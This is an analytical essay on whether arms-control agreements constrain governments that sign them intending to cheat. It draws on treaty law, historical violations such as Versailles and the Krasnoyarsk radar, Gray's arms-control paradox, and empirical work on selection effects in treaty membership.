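# Whether arms-control agreements constrain states that do not intend to comply

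## What arms-control agreements require and what it means for one to constrain a state

An arms-control agreement is a formal promise between states to limit, ban or report on weapons or the means of making them. Governments have made such promises about poison gas, germs, nuclear warheads and missile defences, and some planned from the start to break them. The question is whether a treaty changes anything when a government signs a ban on a weapon, keeps a secret programme to build it, and for years enjoys a reputation for cooperation.

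A government that secretly violates a treaty may still be constrained by it. Its secret programme might be a tenth the size of the one it would have run without the treaty, because a bigger one would be hard to hide. But the programme might also be the same size, or even larger if the government's rivals have disarmed and the weapon is now worth more to whoever still has it. Determining which is true requires comparing what the government did with what it would have done without the treaty, and nobody can observe the latter.

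### Compliance and constraint

Compliance is behaviour that matches what an agreement requires, whatever the reason for it. Constraint is the difference between what a state does under an agreement and what it would have done without one. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala draws nearly the same distinction, between compliance and what he calls effectiveness, in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000). He gives the example of the international whaling treaties, which for most of their history set total quotas at roughly the catch the industry wanted anyway. Compliance looked nearly perfect, but the quotas had very little to do with it. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures and may have caught far more than was allowed. Raustiala makes much the same point about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear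 weapons promise not to acquire them, since many of its members had no plans to do so.

Two hypothetical states join a ban on nerve gas. The first never wanted nerve gas, so it complies fully without being constrained. The second had planned to build 1,000 tonnes but builds only 200, in a disguised plant, because a larger stock would need storage depots and test ranges that foreign satellites could see. The second state is flagrantly violating the ban, but the ban has still constrained it by keeping its stock 800 tonnes smaller than planned. If the treaty were judged by counting violations, the first state would be a success and the second a failure, even though the treaty constrained only the second.

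In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) use this comparison to measure a treaty's "depth", which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth measures what a treaty requires, and they note that what it achieves may be quite different. That difference is the problem posed by insincere signatories, meaning states whose leaders join an agreement already planning to break it or to keep what it forbids.

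Downs and his co-authors suggest two ways to estimate what a state would have done without the treaty: assume that the situation on the day of signing would have continued, or project the earlier trend forward. They admit that both are crude. Say a state has 500 missiles when it signs a freeze and has been adding 50 a year. Ten years later it secretly holds 700. The treaty prevented nothing if the baseline is the signing-day figure, but it prevented 300 missiles if the baseline is the projected trend of 1,000. With weapons, unlike tariffs, the 700 is also a guess. Comparing members of a treaty with non-members does not solve the problem either, because the states that join may be the ones that would have behaved the same way without it. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examines this selection effect.

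Compliance is usually the easier of the two to define, but not always. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same bacteria in the same fermenter can be lawful or unlawful depending on what the owner means to do with them. With dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military purposes, an observer who sees everything in the building may still not know whether the state is complying.

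### Joining, leaving and the missing enforcer

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on how states make and end treaties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that when a treaty needs ratification, signing it shows only that a state is willing to continue the process, though the state must also refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state accepts the treaty's obligations later, by ratifying it. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home (in the United States, from two-thirds of the Senate) and to pass the laws it needs. States that did not sign can usually accede later, with the same legal effect as ratifying.

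Even after a state ratifies a treaty, the treaty's terms may delay its entry into force until other states ratify it too. The Biological Weapons Convention needed 22 ratifications, including those of the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, so for almost three years its signatories had only the weaker duty not to defeat its purpose.

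From that point Article 26 of the Vienna Convention obliges every party to perform the treaty in good faith. The procedure for joining doesn't test for good faith, so a government that ratifies while planning to cheat becomes a party on the same terms as any other. Article 49 lets a state treat its consent as invalid if another negotiating state tricked it into joining. But to use that article against an insincere signatory, the deceived state would presumably need proof of what foreign leaders intended at the time, and a state with evidence that good will probably also have evidence of an ordinary breach.

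States can leave most modern arms-control treaties fairly easily, because a clause lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, required six. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, with twelve months' notice. So a government that stays in and cheats could usually have withdrawn lawfully. It must either see some value in membership, perhaps the restraint of its rivals or access to trade, or fear what others would do if it left openly.

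Enforcement is the action other states take against a violator, from protest and sanctions to rearmament and force. It falls to them because no authority stands above states. Realists, who explain world politics mainly through power and insecurity, start from this absence. As Kreps and Arend (2006) put it in *Why States Follow the Rules*, without a central enforcer no state can trust the others not to threaten it. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention sets out how states can respond to a material breach, roughly a violation of something essential to a treaty's purpose. In a two-state treaty, the other party can suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with many members, all the others can do so by unanimous agreement, and a state that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. A single member can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically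 changes every member's position. These remedies free the injured states from their own promises but do not make the violator stop. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union was one of the five countries with a veto there.

States can respond to a violation only if they know about it. Verification means collecting and judging evidence of whether a party is complying. The least intrusive method is for a state to use its own satellites and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. Many treaties also require each party to declare what it holds and allow inspections to check the declarations. A few allow challenge inspections, which a party can demand at short notice if it suspects another of a violation.

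Good verification does not guarantee that an agreement will constrain a state. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not permit one. The radar was impossible to hide. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) conclude in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a National Institute for Public Policy study, that Soviet leaders went ahead because they expected an American response they could tolerate.

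### The agreements

Most of the evidence on whether treaties restrain governments that would rather cheat comes from eight agreements. The agreements differ widely in what they require and in how compliance can be checked.

| Agreement | What it limited | How parties could check | In force in December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty of Versailles, 1919 (disarmament clauses) | German army of 100,000 men; no tanks, submarines, air force or poison gas | Allied inspectors inside Germany until 1927 | No; Germany repudiated the clauses in 1935 |
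| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not possession | No provision | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by all but five recognised nuclear states | International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, at first mainly of declared material | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | No inspections; complaints go to the Security Council | Yes |
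| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles | National technical means | No; the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections for 13 years; national technical means | No; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons | Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections | Yes |
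| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each for the United States and Russia | Data exchanges, on-site inspections and national technical means | No; it expired in February 2026 |

New START, on the last line of the table, expired on 5 February 2026, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant noted six months later in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). President Trump had declined a Russian offer to keep observing the central limits during negotiations, according to Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, Xiaodon Liang reported in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*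 (2026).

A treaty's long life, as shown in the last column, is weak evidence that it constrains states, because a state that is secretly breaking a treaty without inspections has little reason to leave it. The Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention, which provide for no routine inspections, are still in force, while the INF Treaty and New START, which put inspectors on each side's missile bases, are not.

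### Four kinds of violator

Koch and her co-authors studied Germany after 1919, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, and North Korea. In each case, they asked whether the government had accepted the agreement willingly or under duress, and whether acceptance was a strategic decision or a tactical expedient. Such questions help distinguish four kinds of violator that are all called "cheats".

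Some governments sign arms-control agreements they never intend to keep. The standard example is the Soviet Union, which helped draft the ban on biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it.

Others join because a stronger power leaves them no choice. Germany signed at Versailles after losing a war, and Iraq accepted disarmament in 1991 on terms set by the Security Council. (The Vienna Convention voids a treaty obtained by unlawful force, but Article 75 allows for obligations that lawful measures impose on an aggressor.) Koch and colleagues conclude that governments are more likely to violate agreements they were forced to accept. That is plausible, but all four of their cases are violations, as they acknowledge, and showing who is more likely to comply would also require cases of compliance.

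A government can also join a treaty in good faith and later decide not to comply, or its successor can. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty, within the three years the treaty allowed. More than a decade after the treaty's inspections ended, the United States accused Russia of testing a new missile the treaty banned, and Russia denied it. If the accusation was right, the treaty constrained Moscow heavily for years and then stopped.

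Some governments are divided internally. In Weimar Germany, the republic that followed the First World War, the army was determined to evade the Versailles limits. Civilian leaders either sympathised or, in the judgement of Koch and colleagues, were too weak to resist. Weimar was therefore both coerced and divided, and a minister who assured the Allies that Germany was disarming might have been lying or might not have known about the evasion.

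Outsiders struggle to determine why a state broke an agreement, mainly because the physical evidence is the same whatever the reason. A photograph of a forbidden plant does not show when its owners decided to build it, or who in the capital knew. The documents that would show this are in the violator's own archives, which foreigners usually read only after the regime has fallen or lost a war. In the meantime, every government that gets caught has a motive to offer the most innocent explanation available, such as an ambiguous text or a ministry that lost control of a contractor. Sometimes that explanation is true. A group of scholars whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, holds that deliberate defiance may not be the usual cause of non-compliance, and attributes more of it to unclear rules, weak administrations and economic or social changes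 that nobody controls.

A violator's behavior after discovery also reveals little about whether it intends to comply. Koch and colleagues found that Weimar Germany, Iraq and North Korea all responded to exposure with partial compliance. For the first few years, a government that is moving toward compliance looks much like one that is stalling, yet the right response depends on which it is doing. New terms might satisfy a government that has changed its mind, and publicity might strengthen civilians against their own army, but neither does much against leaders who never meant to comply.

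Governments can also wrongly conclude that a state still has banned weapons. Iraq hid weapons programmes from inspectors in the early 1990s and obstructed inspections for years afterwards. By 2003 the American and British governments took this as a sign that it still had stockpiles. They invaded, but the search teams that followed the troops found none.

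## The case that agreements bind only the states that mean to keep them

Foreign governments believed Iraq was cheating when most of its weapons were already gone. Sceptics of arms control think democracies much more often make the opposite mistake, continuing to treat a treaty as a success while the other side breaks it. Most of these sceptics are American strategists, and many have held senior posts in the Pentagon or the State Department. The newest book-length version of their case is Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, the Virginia think tank that also published Koch and colleagues' study of violations.

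### Why a treaty would bind one side more than the other

A government that plans to cheat gives up very little by signing, since it can secretly keep whatever it has promised to destroy, and it often gets the rewards early. Koch and colleagues found that North Korea collected economic benefits under an agreement with the United States while continuing its hidden nuclear work. Sometimes a state can benefit just by offering to negotiate. Christopher Ford, a former assistant secretary of state, gave a Soviet example at a 2025 symposium, published as the National Institute for Public Policy's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026). After deploying a new generation of missiles in the late 1970s, Moscow began proposing a "nuclear freeze" at the United Nations. A freeze then would have required little sacrifice from the Soviet Union and stopped the Americans from catching up.

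After signing, a violator has to keep its secret, which is easier for a closed government because no opposition party asks where the money went and no newspaper looks for the plant. Even a superpower's intelligence services may be unable to tell whether it has cheated. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a Heritage Foundation paper against a global ban on nuclear explosions, Spring (1999) cited press reports that Russia might have set off a small underground test that September. American analysts could not decide whether it had. Spring thought an elaborate monitoring system that misses small tests could be worse than none, because people would take a lack of evidence of cheating as evidence of compliance.

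Dodge argues that the separation of powers and the relative openness of American government make it nearly impossible for the United States to violate an agreement deliberately. A secret programme would need money from Congress and the silence of everyone who worked on it, any of whom might go to a reporter or a court. J.D. Crouch, a former deputy national security adviser, said at the National Institute for Public Policy symposium that, in his experience, American officials try to stay well away from breaking even the spirit of a treaty, while their Russian counterparts read the text for loopholes.

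A state that complies with an arms-control treaty disarms more than one that cheats. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each and sign a treaty that limits each to 500. One cuts its arsenal to 500. The other publicly destroys 200 missiles and hides the rest of its excess, which leaves it with 800. The treaty has constrained the violator, which has 200 fewer missiles than it would have had, but it has also turned an even balance into an 800-to-500 disadvantage for the state that complied. Sceptics can therefore accept that treaties have some effect on violators, because a larger effect on the states that comply is enough for their case.

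Sceptics say that democratic leaders put off leaving a treaty the other side is violating, because exposing the violation would discredit their own diplomacy and might oblige them to ask voters for more military spending. Ford's example is the INF Treaty. By his account, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in 2008 and Washington knew not long afterwards, but the Obama administration did not publicly declare a violation until 2014, and the United States did not withdraw until 2019. He said the British, French and German governments took a painfully long time even to agree that there was a violation, because they feared that agreeing would end the treaty. Russia denied the charge, but many people outside the sceptical camp also believe it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2024), for example, describes the American withdrawal as following a Russian violation.

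Dodge finds the same reluctance in the 1930s. Germany announced its battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons. When doubts arose, the Admiralty's director of plans, who had helped negotiate the Anglo-German naval treaty, replied that Britain's main safeguard was the good faith of the signatories. The Admiralty did not fully accept that the ship displaced 41,700 tons until seventeen months after the Royal Navy had sunk it.

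Her most recent case is New START. Before the Senate approved the treaty, the State Department said that cheating would have serious consequences for Russia, since the United States could load many more warheads onto its missiles and bombers. Russia later blocked inspections, and in 2023 President Putin suspended its participation. Dodge says the United States used none of the responses it had advertised. This is good evidence that governments overstate beforehand how firmly they will react, but weaker evidence that Russia gained militarily, because refusing inspectors is a different violation from exceeding the warhead limit. Dodge rightly answers that proof of cheating would be hard to find once the inspectors had gone, but this does not show that Russia exceeded the limit.

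The sceptics' claim that treaties disarmed the West is weaker. Dodge quotes William Van Cleave, who took part in the Cold War strategic arms talks, as saying that Western democracies always have arms control even without agreements, because budgets, the press and public opinion limit weapons. If he was right, a good part of the restraint she blames on treaties would have happened anyway. Nuclear testing is an awkward example for her because the United States has kept to the test ban's terms since the Senate rejected it in 1999. She argues that the country lost much of its skill in making warheads while Russia and China accepted no such restriction, but no ratified treaty required it to stop testing. Measuring how much an agreement held back the honest side requires knowing what that side would have built without it, which is as hard to establish for the United States as for the Soviet Union.

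### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a British-born strategist whose work influenced American nuclear policy from the 1970s on, argued in his 1992 book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* that arms control regimes worth having are "achievable only between states who do not need them". He called this the arms control paradox.

Gray argues that states arm because they want things that other states refuse to give them, or fear that others will take what they have. When the quarrel is serious, a limit on weapons would be very useful, but each government wants its weapons for that quarrel and won't sign away any that matter. If the quarrel ends, both will sign, but by then they would have cut their forces even without an agreement. Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, a tribute to Gray, summarizes the argument as the claim that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant".

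The paradox would hold even between two honest enemies, because neither would agree to anything that hurt it. That makes it a separate claim from the argument about unequal obedience, and the two don't fit together very well. Dodge relies on both, but if the treaties that enemies sign are unimportant, they cannot also have disarmed the West. She could reconcile the claims by stressing that Gray was writing about regimes "worthy of the name", so that enemies do sign treaties, but only bad ones that one side honours and the other exploits. But then treaties between enemies can matter a great deal, and it is hard to call them "unimportant".

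The paradox implies that hostile states will end up with no treaty, or with one that limits weapons neither of them much wanted. Deep cuts will come only after political relations improve, and when hostility returns, the treaties will lapse or states will break them. Payne thinks the record fits these predictions. He argues that American efforts to steer the Soviet arsenal through negotiation mostly failed until relations improved with the collapse of the Soviet Union, and failed again once Russia and the United States had fallen out. He also cites Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who concluded that the success of arms control depended on political relations much more than the reverse.

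Trachtenberg (2025) took his title, *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, from Gray's subtitle and applied Gray's argument to the present. He argues that Russia and China both want to displace the United States as the leading power and are building up their militaries to do so, and that neither will therefore accept a meaningful limit. His forecast looks right so far, since New START has expired with no successor and the three presidents' statement at Shenzhen contained no steps towards limits.

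The argument looks weaker given how New START ended, because Russia had offered to keep to the central limits and President Trump turned the offer down. Ford argued at the National Institute for Public Policy symposium that Putin wanted to hold the United States to its existing numbers just as experts in both American parties were concluding that it needed more. He may well be right about the motive. But if a rival's refusal to accept limits and its offer to accept them, read as a trap, both count as support for the argument, it is hard to say what Russia could do that would count against it.

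The same trouble affects the historical evidence. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, forty years of diplomacy between Washington and Moscow produced nine major nuclear treaties and agreements and a steep reduction in weapons. Someone who accepts the paradox can explain away all nine. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles during the Cold War, but they can call it unimportant because Mikhail Gorbachev was already seeking better relations. They can say that agreements from colder years either collapsed or limited too little. A fair test would first measure how hostile two states were, perhaps from their crises, military budgets and official statements in the preceding years, without considering whether they reached an agreement. It would then check what their agreements changed. Sceptics have mostly argued from narrative history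 instead, which makes it easy to date the improvement in relations to just before the treaty.

In *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Perkovich answers the paradox by arguing that influence runs both ways, and that pursuing restraint can help to create or reinforce better relations. This is plausible, although Brown's verdict suggests that this was the weaker of the two influences. Another answer is that enemies may sign a treaty because each expects to come out ahead. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), policymakers have historically pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Koch and colleagues think that the Soviet Union, for its part, wanted to hold back the American missile-defence system and free money for its offensive missiles. Even bitter rivals can find something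 to trade if they value different weapons differently.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a hard case for Gray, partly because of a concession by Spring, who thought the treaty had made war more likely and cited evidence that the Soviet Union had violated it from the outset. In a footnote, Spring added that without the treaty the Soviets would "almost certainly" have undertaken a more ambitious national missile defence. He offered no evidence for this judgement, but it runs against his paper's general argument. If he is right, a treaty between rivals limited the missile defence the Soviet Union built, even though it cheated. Gray could reply that the two countries signed it in 1972, during détente, when relations had already eased. But the Soviet Union went on to expand its offensive arsenal, so the rivalry was far from over.

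Gray also made the milder claim that "arms control works best when least needed", which a contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022) quotes. This is much easier to accept because it describes a tendency. A few useful treaties between enemies would not refute it, and it allows for agreements that work badly but are better than nothing.

### Four violations and twelve questions

Koch and colleagues tried to study cheating more systematically. They chose four historical cases in which the violation is undisputed and events unfolded over years, so they could trace how the violator and the enforcers reacted to each other. They asked the same twelve questions about each case, including how willingly the government had accepted its obligations, what sort of government it was, what it hoped to gain, how easily it could hide the weapons, which penalties and inducements other states tried,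 and which side cared more about the outcome.

| Violator | How it came to accept the agreement | What it expected if it cheated | How the violation ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany (Versailles) | Under duress, after defeat | To escape detection or severe punishment | Open repudiation, then world war |
| Soviet Union (Krasnoyarsk radar) | Willingly | Quick detection and a mild response | Soviet admission and dismantling |
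| Iraq (Security Council resolutions) | Under duress, after defeat | To escape detection or severe punishment | Invasion |
| North Korea (nuclear agreements) | Mostly by choice, as a tactical expedient | To escape detection or severe punishment | Unresolved |

The prospect of getting caught did not prevent any of the violations, and only the radar dispute ended both peacefully and in compliance. Koch and colleagues conclude that authoritarian governments are more prone to cheat because they are secretive, answer to nobody and have little respect for law. Since Weimar Germany cheated even though it was a democracy, they add that respect for the rule of law matters more than elections. They also refine their finding about duress, noting that a country that has suffered total defeat, like West Germany after 1945, may accept disarmament more readily than one whose army and leaders survive.

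They give most weight to unequal stakes. In three of the four cases, the violator wanted its weapons much more than the other states wanted compliance. The radar was the exception, and they credit that outcome first to American persistence and second to Gorbachev's arrival. Dodge, writing for the same institute, reverses that order and attributes the Soviet admission to political change in Moscow. If she is right, the study contains no clear case in which outside pressure short of war brought a violator back into full compliance.

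All four cases are violations, so they were bound to show that nothing had deterred the violator. Koch and colleagues reply that agreements nobody has ever violated are rare. That is a strange standard, because it counts a treaty as violated even if 180 members comply and one cheats, or if the violator ends up with only a tenth of what it would otherwise have built.

The finding about authoritarian governments has a similar weakness. Koch herself told the National Institute for Public Policy symposium that the United States is now interested in arms control only with authoritarian states. If most of its negotiating partners are dictatorships, most of the cheats will be too, even if dictatorships cheat no more often than other states. Showing that they do cheat more often would also require counting the dictatorships that complied. The argument from stakes is more convincing, since the four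 disputes did end differently. But historians have to judge how much each side cared partly from how long it held out, so the explanation is a little circular.

Even this sample contains signs of constraint. Koch and colleagues report that fear of detection and its consequences somewhat deterred Weimar Germany and Iraq. Germany's army shrank to far below its pre-war size, and Iraq secretly destroyed nearly all its banned weapons. Both governments had also just lost wars, so the written terms alone can't explain these reductions.

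### Whether better verification would answer the sceptics

Sceptics disagree about how far their case extends. Dodge applies it to nearly all arms control. She points out that the Allies had almost unlimited access to Germany in the first years after Versailles and still failed to stop the violations, and she concludes that better inspection cannot solve a political problem. She thinks the United States would probably be safer without arms control treaties as it has practised them. Spring objected chiefly to agreements that nobody could verify or enforce, and accepted that arms control under strict standards can add to security. Ford told the symposium that he was not a die-hard sceptic. Koch and colleagues fall somewhere in between. They think the INF Treaty clearly served American interests when Reagan signed it, and for future treaties they advise "verify but still don't trust".

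The INF Treaty shows why this disagreement is hard to settle. Its inspections ended in 2001, and according to Ford, Russia began testing the banned missile seven years later. That timing would make sense if inspections had been restraining Russia. But relations between Russia and the West had also worsened by then, so Gray would have predicted the same timing.

Some sceptics even defend a treaty that they expect governments to break. Koch and colleagues say that certain agreements that can't be verified and will inevitably be violated might still be valuable for setting international norms, and they name the Biological Weapons Convention as a good example. A government that rejects the norm may still have to work around it by disguising its plants, avoiding open tests and trusting fewer people with the secret. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms*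 (1993), Gray compared the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a Roman emperor's ban on selling weapons to the barbarians, and called it only an inconvenience to governments that want the bomb. But an inconvenience is still a constraint, and the word could cover a delay of six months or of twenty years.

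## The case that agreements mostly record what states already intend, and the case that they change it

States keep most of the treaties they join, although sceptics of arms control argue mostly from violations. Louis Henkin, an American international lawyer, wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, point out that people often repeat this sentence but nobody seems to have supplied evidence for it. Still, scholars who agree on little else accept that compliance is generally high, but disagree about why.

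Abram and Antonia Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, think that states usually mean to keep the treaties they sign, partly because negotiating and running a treaty changes what they want. Downs and colleagues think that states mostly sign treaties that require little beyond what they already planned to do. If a government signs in bad faith, the Chayeses' view implies that the treaty might gradually change its aims from within, while Downs and colleagues' view implies that the treaty will restrain it only as far as other states are ready to punish it.

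### How a treaty might change what a government wants

Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply with treaties. They don't claim to have proved it, and they say the realist view, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is also an assumption. Counting cases of compliance and violation wouldn't settle the matter. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan, and it is hard to weigh the borders it respected against the two invasions. They prefer their own assumption because it points to practical ways of improving compliance, whereas the realist one leads to sanctions, which are costly and hard to organise.

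Their account of why states comply starts inside ministries. No government has the staff to reconsider every commitment every year, so officials follow existing rules, including treaties, unless something has clearly changed. Officials who dislike a treaty can argue about what its words mean, but anyone who proposes breaking it outright must work hard to persuade colleagues. Some of those colleagues may have helped write it. In the early years of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the post-war trade treaty, the officials who had drafted the rules kept meeting to apply them and would have found a violation personally embarrassing.

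Domestic law and politics can add to this pressure. In the United States and many other countries, a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law. Ratification also takes a coalition, and Simmons and Hopkins (2005) note in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that some members will want the treaty because it constrains the government.

In an example from Chayes and Chayes, the Reagan administration wanted a space-based missile defence and had adopted a broad reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that would have allowed full testing, but Congress insisted on the traditional, narrower reading. The Defense Department therefore set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the missile-defence programme, to check every planned test against detailed rules. The unit satisfied itself that each device, as tested, could not work as part of a real defence, usually because it had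 too little power. The rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. Even so, the treaty affected how an administration that disliked it ran its tests.

It did so because Congress could insist, which makes the argument harder to extend to dictatorships. Dodge could cite the same episode for her claim that treaties bind democracies more tightly than their rivals. Chayes and Chayes suggest that the Soviet government prepared its negotiating positions in broadly the same way as the American one, though its ministries were more isolated from each other. That isolation matters a great deal when a signatory is insincere, because officials can hold their government to a treaty only if they know what it is doing, and leaders who plan to cheat will hide the programme from colleagues who might object.

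A treaty may also make building a weapon more politically damaging. Without the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Soviet Union could lawfully have built a nationwide defence, and the United States would have responded with its own defence or some other limited step. Chayes and Chayes argue that building the same defence in breach of the treaty would have provoked a broad hostile reaction and damaged relations for a long time. That prospect could restrain even a cynical government if it expected the breach to be discovered and to cause outrage. In the case of the Krasnoyarsk radar, however, Soviet leaders apparently expected little outrage.

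If most states mean to comply, most lapses need another explanation, such as ambiguity in the treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union put some of them as far as 400 kilometres from the border. The United States did not object, and some observers thought its silence encouraged Moscow to build another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border. The United States tested limits too, putting opaque shelters over missile silos while modifying them, despite a promise not to obstruct Soviet satellites through deliberate concealment.

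Governments may also lack the means to do what they promised. When the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states inherited a duty to destroy nuclear weapons, and many of them may not have had the money or expertise to do it. Finally, treaties that aim at social and economic change take time to carry out, so a state can look like a violator while it is still working toward compliance.

Capacity and delay are weak excuses for breaking a weapons ban. Chayes and Chayes themselves observe that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The same is true of producing anthrax. Destroying old stocks takes money and time, and dual-use work raises real questions of interpretation, but a government that hides a production line doesn't have a capacity problem. Chayes and Chayes also judge that the Soviet violations Washington alleged every year were all open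 to argument, except the Krasnoyarsk radar. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme should have been a second exception, because no reasonable reading of the 1972 convention permits it.

Chayes and Chayes argue that deliberate violations are rare, citing a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane of two hundred years of American foreign relations. He found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment had become so inconvenient that there was a serious question of whether to keep it. His survey covers only one democracy, and it counts promises that became inconvenient, not promises made in bad faith. Rarity is also less reassuring for weapons, because one secret nuclear arsenal could defeat the purpose of a nuclear ban, whereas one cheat in fifty does little damage to a fishing agreement.

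### Why undemanding treaties are easy to keep

Governments choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect the parties to break continually. A good compliance record therefore can't show whether states would keep a demanding treaty without the threat of punishment. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that cut nothing. She counts equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched from Mahler to easier music, such as Haydn.

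Their argument that demanding treaties need stronger punishment starts with two rivals who each gain something every year from a treaty they both keep. Either could gain more for a while by cheating, until the other found out and suspended the treaty for some years. Cheating leaves a state better off unless it loses more from the suspension than it gained by cheating. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that the other side discovers the cheating after one year and that each government values a gain next year at 95 per cent of the same gain this year.

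| Treaty | Yearly value to each side if both comply | Extra gain from one year of cheating | Suspension needed to make cheating unprofitable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small cut | 10 | 2 | 1 year |
| Larger cut | 30 | 70 | 3 years |
| Near-abolition | 40 | 1,000 | None is long enough |

Deeper cuts benefit both sides more, but the gain from cheating grows faster than that benefit, because a hidden arsenal is worth more when the other side has fewer weapons. In the last row, even the permanent loss of 40 a year has a present value of 760, so the 1,000 gained by cheating outweighs it.

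Downs and colleagues did a similar calculation for two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs the threat of two periods of punishment. Permanent punishment, the harshest in their model, can support a cut of at most about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but there will be a ceiling wherever the temptation to cheat grows fast enough as cuts deepen.

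Bad faith makes no difference in this model. Every government in it would cheat if cheating paid, and the treaty holds anyway when the expected punishment is big enough. That is good news about insincere signatories, but it depends on the other side finding out. If the cheating stayed secret for ten years instead of one, the violator would collect ten years of gains before the punishment started. (Formal models of monitoring deal with this problem.)

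It also depends on other states being willing to punish, and the managerial school, to which Chayes and Chayes belong, doubts that they will be. Retaliation can set off a long series of reprisals, and in a treaty with many members it hurts states that have done nothing wrong. If one member of the Biological Weapons Convention cheated, the others could in theory respond by making germ weapons. That would threaten innocent neighbours as much as the violator, and most members don't want germ weapons.

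Downs and colleagues treat depth as a property of a treaty, but it also varies by member. A ban on nuclear weapons could be shallow for 180 members and very deep for five with half-built reactors and hostile neighbours. We then couldn't predict whether the five would comply from the fact that the 180 did.

### A test on currency rules

Political scientists have tried to separate a treaty's effect from the intentions of the states that join it, and one instructive attempt concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement commits countries that accept it to let people obtain foreign currency for ordinary international payments, such as those for imports. Each member decides when to accept. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that, after allowing for other measurable differences, countries that had accepted were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict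 such payments than countries that had not.

Von Stein reanalysed her data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. In the raw figures, signatories imposed restrictions in about 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in about 76 per cent. Von Stein argued that treating this gap as the treaty's effect would be like testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. Among countries that eventually signed, the share imposing restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signing. The IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had lifted their restrictions, so having few restrictions may have led countries to sign, rather than the other way round.

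Some of the reasons a government signs, such as how strongly its leaders believe in open markets, don't appear in any dataset. To correct for this, von Stein adapted a method associated with the economist James Heckman, which estimates one equation for whether a country signs and another for whether it restricts payments. If the countries that sign more readily than their measured characteristics predict also restrict less than predicted, the method attributes this to a hidden common cause and removes it from the treaty's estimated effect. The effect fell to 13 points, and von Stein concluded that the commitment did little by itself to constrain governments.

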